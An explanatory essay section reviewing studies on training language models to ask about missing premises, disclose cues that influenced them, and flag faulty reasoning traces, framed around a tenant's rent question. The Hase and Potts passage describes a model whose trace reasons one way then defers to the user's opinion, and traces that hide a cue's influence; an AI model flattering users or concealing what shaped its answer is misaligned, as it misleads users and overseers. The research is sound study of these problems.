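Someone who doesn't know what to ask would benefit most from a model that asks questions first. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models to do this with ACA-RL, a reinforcement learning method that scores each of a model's replies and makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The training needed many questions with a known gap. To make them, Tong and colleagues had a language model graph how the facts in a complete maths problem lead to its answer. They then removed or altered a fact on that path and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. In one complete problem, a contestant answers ten questions, gaining 5 points for each right answer and losing 2 for each wrong one. She scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version leaves out how many points each answer gains or loses, so seven is only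 one possible answer. If a right answer gained 4 points and a wrong one lost 7, she would have got nine right.

They made 120,000 such problems and mixed them with complete ones, so that about 30 percent of the training questions were incomplete. A language model sorted each reply into one of five categories. They also used these categories to score the finished model on a benchmark. The last column shows the categories applied to the tenant.

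| Reply to a question with a gap | Reward in training | Benchmark score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 | 100 | "Is that before or after tax?" |
| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | 75 | "Yes, if your take-home pay is at least 3,600." |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 | 50 | "I can't tell from this." |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 | "Assuming 3,600 is your take-home pay, yes." |
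| Answers without mentioning the gap | −1.0 | 0 | "Yes." |

The penalty for a stated assumption is debatable. The fourth reply differs from the conditional answer by only a few words, and it names the premise, so the tenant could catch the mistake at once. Declining to answer earns a higher reward but tells her less. The penalty makes more sense for a maths problem with an invented number, which the reader can't check against anything.

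The benchmark contains 274 human-checked incomplete problems. Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with two other training methods, one that rewards only right answers to complete problems and one that teaches a model to say "I don't know". The last two columns show accuracy on complete school maths problems.

| Model | Benchmark: right answers only | Benchmark: "I don't know" | Benchmark: ACA-RL | Maths: right answers only | Maths: ACA-RL |
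|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 84.2% | 81.4% |

All three models scored much higher than when trained on right answers alone. But a model that always declined would score 50, so averages of 52 to 57 don't mean that the models usually asked a useful question. Declining became common early in training, while questions and conditional answers increased more slowly. The small lead over the "I don't know" training may also come from the scoring, because ACA-RL optimised the same five categories the benchmark uses.

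Training on right answers reduced the Qwen models' scores from 22.8 to 8.7 and from 29.2 to 5.3, which supports part of what Fan and colleagues suspected about missing premises. But Llama's score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2.

A model trained to detect gaps may also generate needless questions. Tong and colleagues did not count these directly, but accuracy on the complete maths problems was 2 to 4 points lower than after training on right answers alone. Accuracy was 82 percent in a smaller run in which half of the training questions had a gap, compared with 90 percent when 30 percent had one. Some of the additional errors may have been unnecessary questions or refusals. On a broader test of complete problems, Qwen3-8B did equally well with either kind of training.

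Some of the benefit may be available without new training. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, the version trained only on right answers declined to answer 74 percent of the problems in one unanswerable set and 52 percent in another. A user could add that instruction to any question, but it doesn't make the model name the missing fact. A different prompt that asked the model to express its uncertainty raised the benchmark score only to 9.6.

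If ACA-RL worked on the tenant's question, the reply she sees would include a premise that had not appeared in any text. But no users took part in the study. The training problems also had gaps that made a definite answer impossible, whereas the tenant's question looks complete because "I earn 3,600 a month" is a normal way to state income. Tong and colleagues caution that their problems may not capture the looser ambiguity of real requests.

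### Training models to state what they relied on

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to admit when a cue had influenced them. Suppose x is the tenant's question with the letting agent's remark, and x′ is the same question without it. The model writes a trace r and an answer y to x, and separately gives an answer y′ to x′. A second model g, the simulator, then tries to predict y′. The trace passes if

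g(x, r, y, x′) = y′.

If the remark changed the answer from no to yes, the simulator can predict the original "no" only if the trace reveals the remark's influence. When a trace fails, the model has up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states that influence. Training then makes the successful rewrites more likely and the failed traces less likely. This is meant to make the model disclose its reliance on the agent, not to stop that reliance.

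For gpt-oss-120b, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12 to 87 percent on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator wrongly reported an influence in less than 3 percent of the other cases. If a cue decided one answer in 20, at least 60 percent of its reports of influence would be right. The method also worked on cues that were not used in training, but it helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For these, a combined score of detection and false alarms rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer.

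In one example, the model was asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut. The user thought it was acceptable, and the model agreed both before and after training. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its trace but gave other reasons for agreeing. (Hase and Potts write that the trace didn't mention the opinion, but the one they print does.) After training, the model argued in its trace that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The final answer was a single letter in both cases, so a user who saw only that letter would gain nothing from the more honest trace.

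The tenant's false premise about her pay is also not a cue added to the prompt. A second set of experiments comes closer to her case because it used related questions of many kinds instead of added cues. In her case, a simulator could predict the answers about other flats only if the trace revealed which income the model used. In these experiments, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not better traces. The large gains for planted cues are therefore a poor guide to premises that the model supplies itself. All the readers in these tests were models, so it is unknown how much the new traces would help people.

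In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to organise their reasoning under fixed headings. The model restates the problem, lists the facts, makes a plan, works through it, gives the answer and rates its own confidence from 0 to 10. The list of facts resembles the editable lists in the data-analysis tools, except that the model writes it as part of its trace and the user can't change it. A product could show this short list while hiding the rest of the trace.

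Sun and colleagues tested whether models acknowledge a hint, in this case a professor's opinion that gave the right answer. When the hint changed an answer from wrong to right, the largest ReFIne model acknowledged the hint in 86 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 66 to 89 percent for a model with ordinary training.

The list may still miss the tenant's premise. The instructions used to produce the training examples told the model to include only information "stated or directly implied in the problem". For her question, the list would probably read "monthly income: 3,600; rent: 1,200". The model could then divide 3,600 by 3 without specifying the kind of pay. A model judge found that the reasoning used only the listed facts in at least 97 percent of traces, but the tenant's trace would also pass that check. One part of the reward only tested whether the words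 "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appeared in the reasoning.

Training for the confidence score rewarded a low Brier score, the measure of calibration used in the experiment with logic problems. The largest model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 3 points on average on a set of competition maths problems, and by about 20 on graduate-level science questions. A low confidence score could prompt a user to check an answer, but it wouldn't show which premise to check. If the model's reasoning didn't take tax into account, its confidence score would probably be high.

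Sun and colleagues also report that human raters and a second model judge preferred ReFIne's traces. These ratings don't show whether the tidier format helps readers catch a false premise.

### Warnings from the course of a trace

A program can also look for signs of trouble in how a trace develops, without checking whether each sentence is true. Sourav and Balwani (2026) did this in *The Tell-Tale Trace* with logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets all the listed conditions. The program labels each sentence by its role, such as planning, assigning values, verifying or backtracking, and measures how often the trace repeats itself and how soon it moves to an answer.

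Incorrect reasoning traces from Llama3-8B repeated the same kinds of step more than correct traces from Qwen3-14B and began to wrap up earlier, but they mentioned about as many of the conditions. The differences were much smaller in a comparison with a larger Llama model. The table shows how often the program warned of a wrong answer before the model gave it, on puzzles not used to calibrate the program.

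| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning, in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 |

Sourav and Balwani acknowledge that they set a threshold for these warnings without working out how many false alarms it would cause. The number could be high. For example, if a model is wrong on one question in five, and the program flags 80 percent of the wrong traces and 30 percent of the right ones, six in ten of its warnings would be false. Model checkers instructed to look for missing premises had the same problem with false alarms.

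Such a program needs the full trace, but a provider could run it privately and warn users without publishing the reasoning. In principle, it could also flag a trace whose false premise is never stated, but the tenant's trace is only a few lines long and contains no repetition to detect. The program doesn't identify faulty steps or premises.

Some of the study's puzzles had no solution, but the models often proceeded as if one existed, which closely resembles a hidden assumption. They tried out values and declared success when they should have looked for a contradiction. For these puzzles, the signs before the final answer identified wrong traces little better than chance.

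Asking again was much more effective if the prompt addressed the mistake. Llama3-70B had wrongly claimed a solution 52 times. A general request for another careful attempt corrected 6 of these answers, while a prompt to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions corrected 44. The second prompt was longer and more detailed, which may account for part of the difference. The researchers also used it only on answers they already knew were wrong.

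The tenant could ask the general question, "Are you sure?", or the specific one, "Could the 3,600 be before tax?", but she would ask the specific one only if she already suspected the premise.
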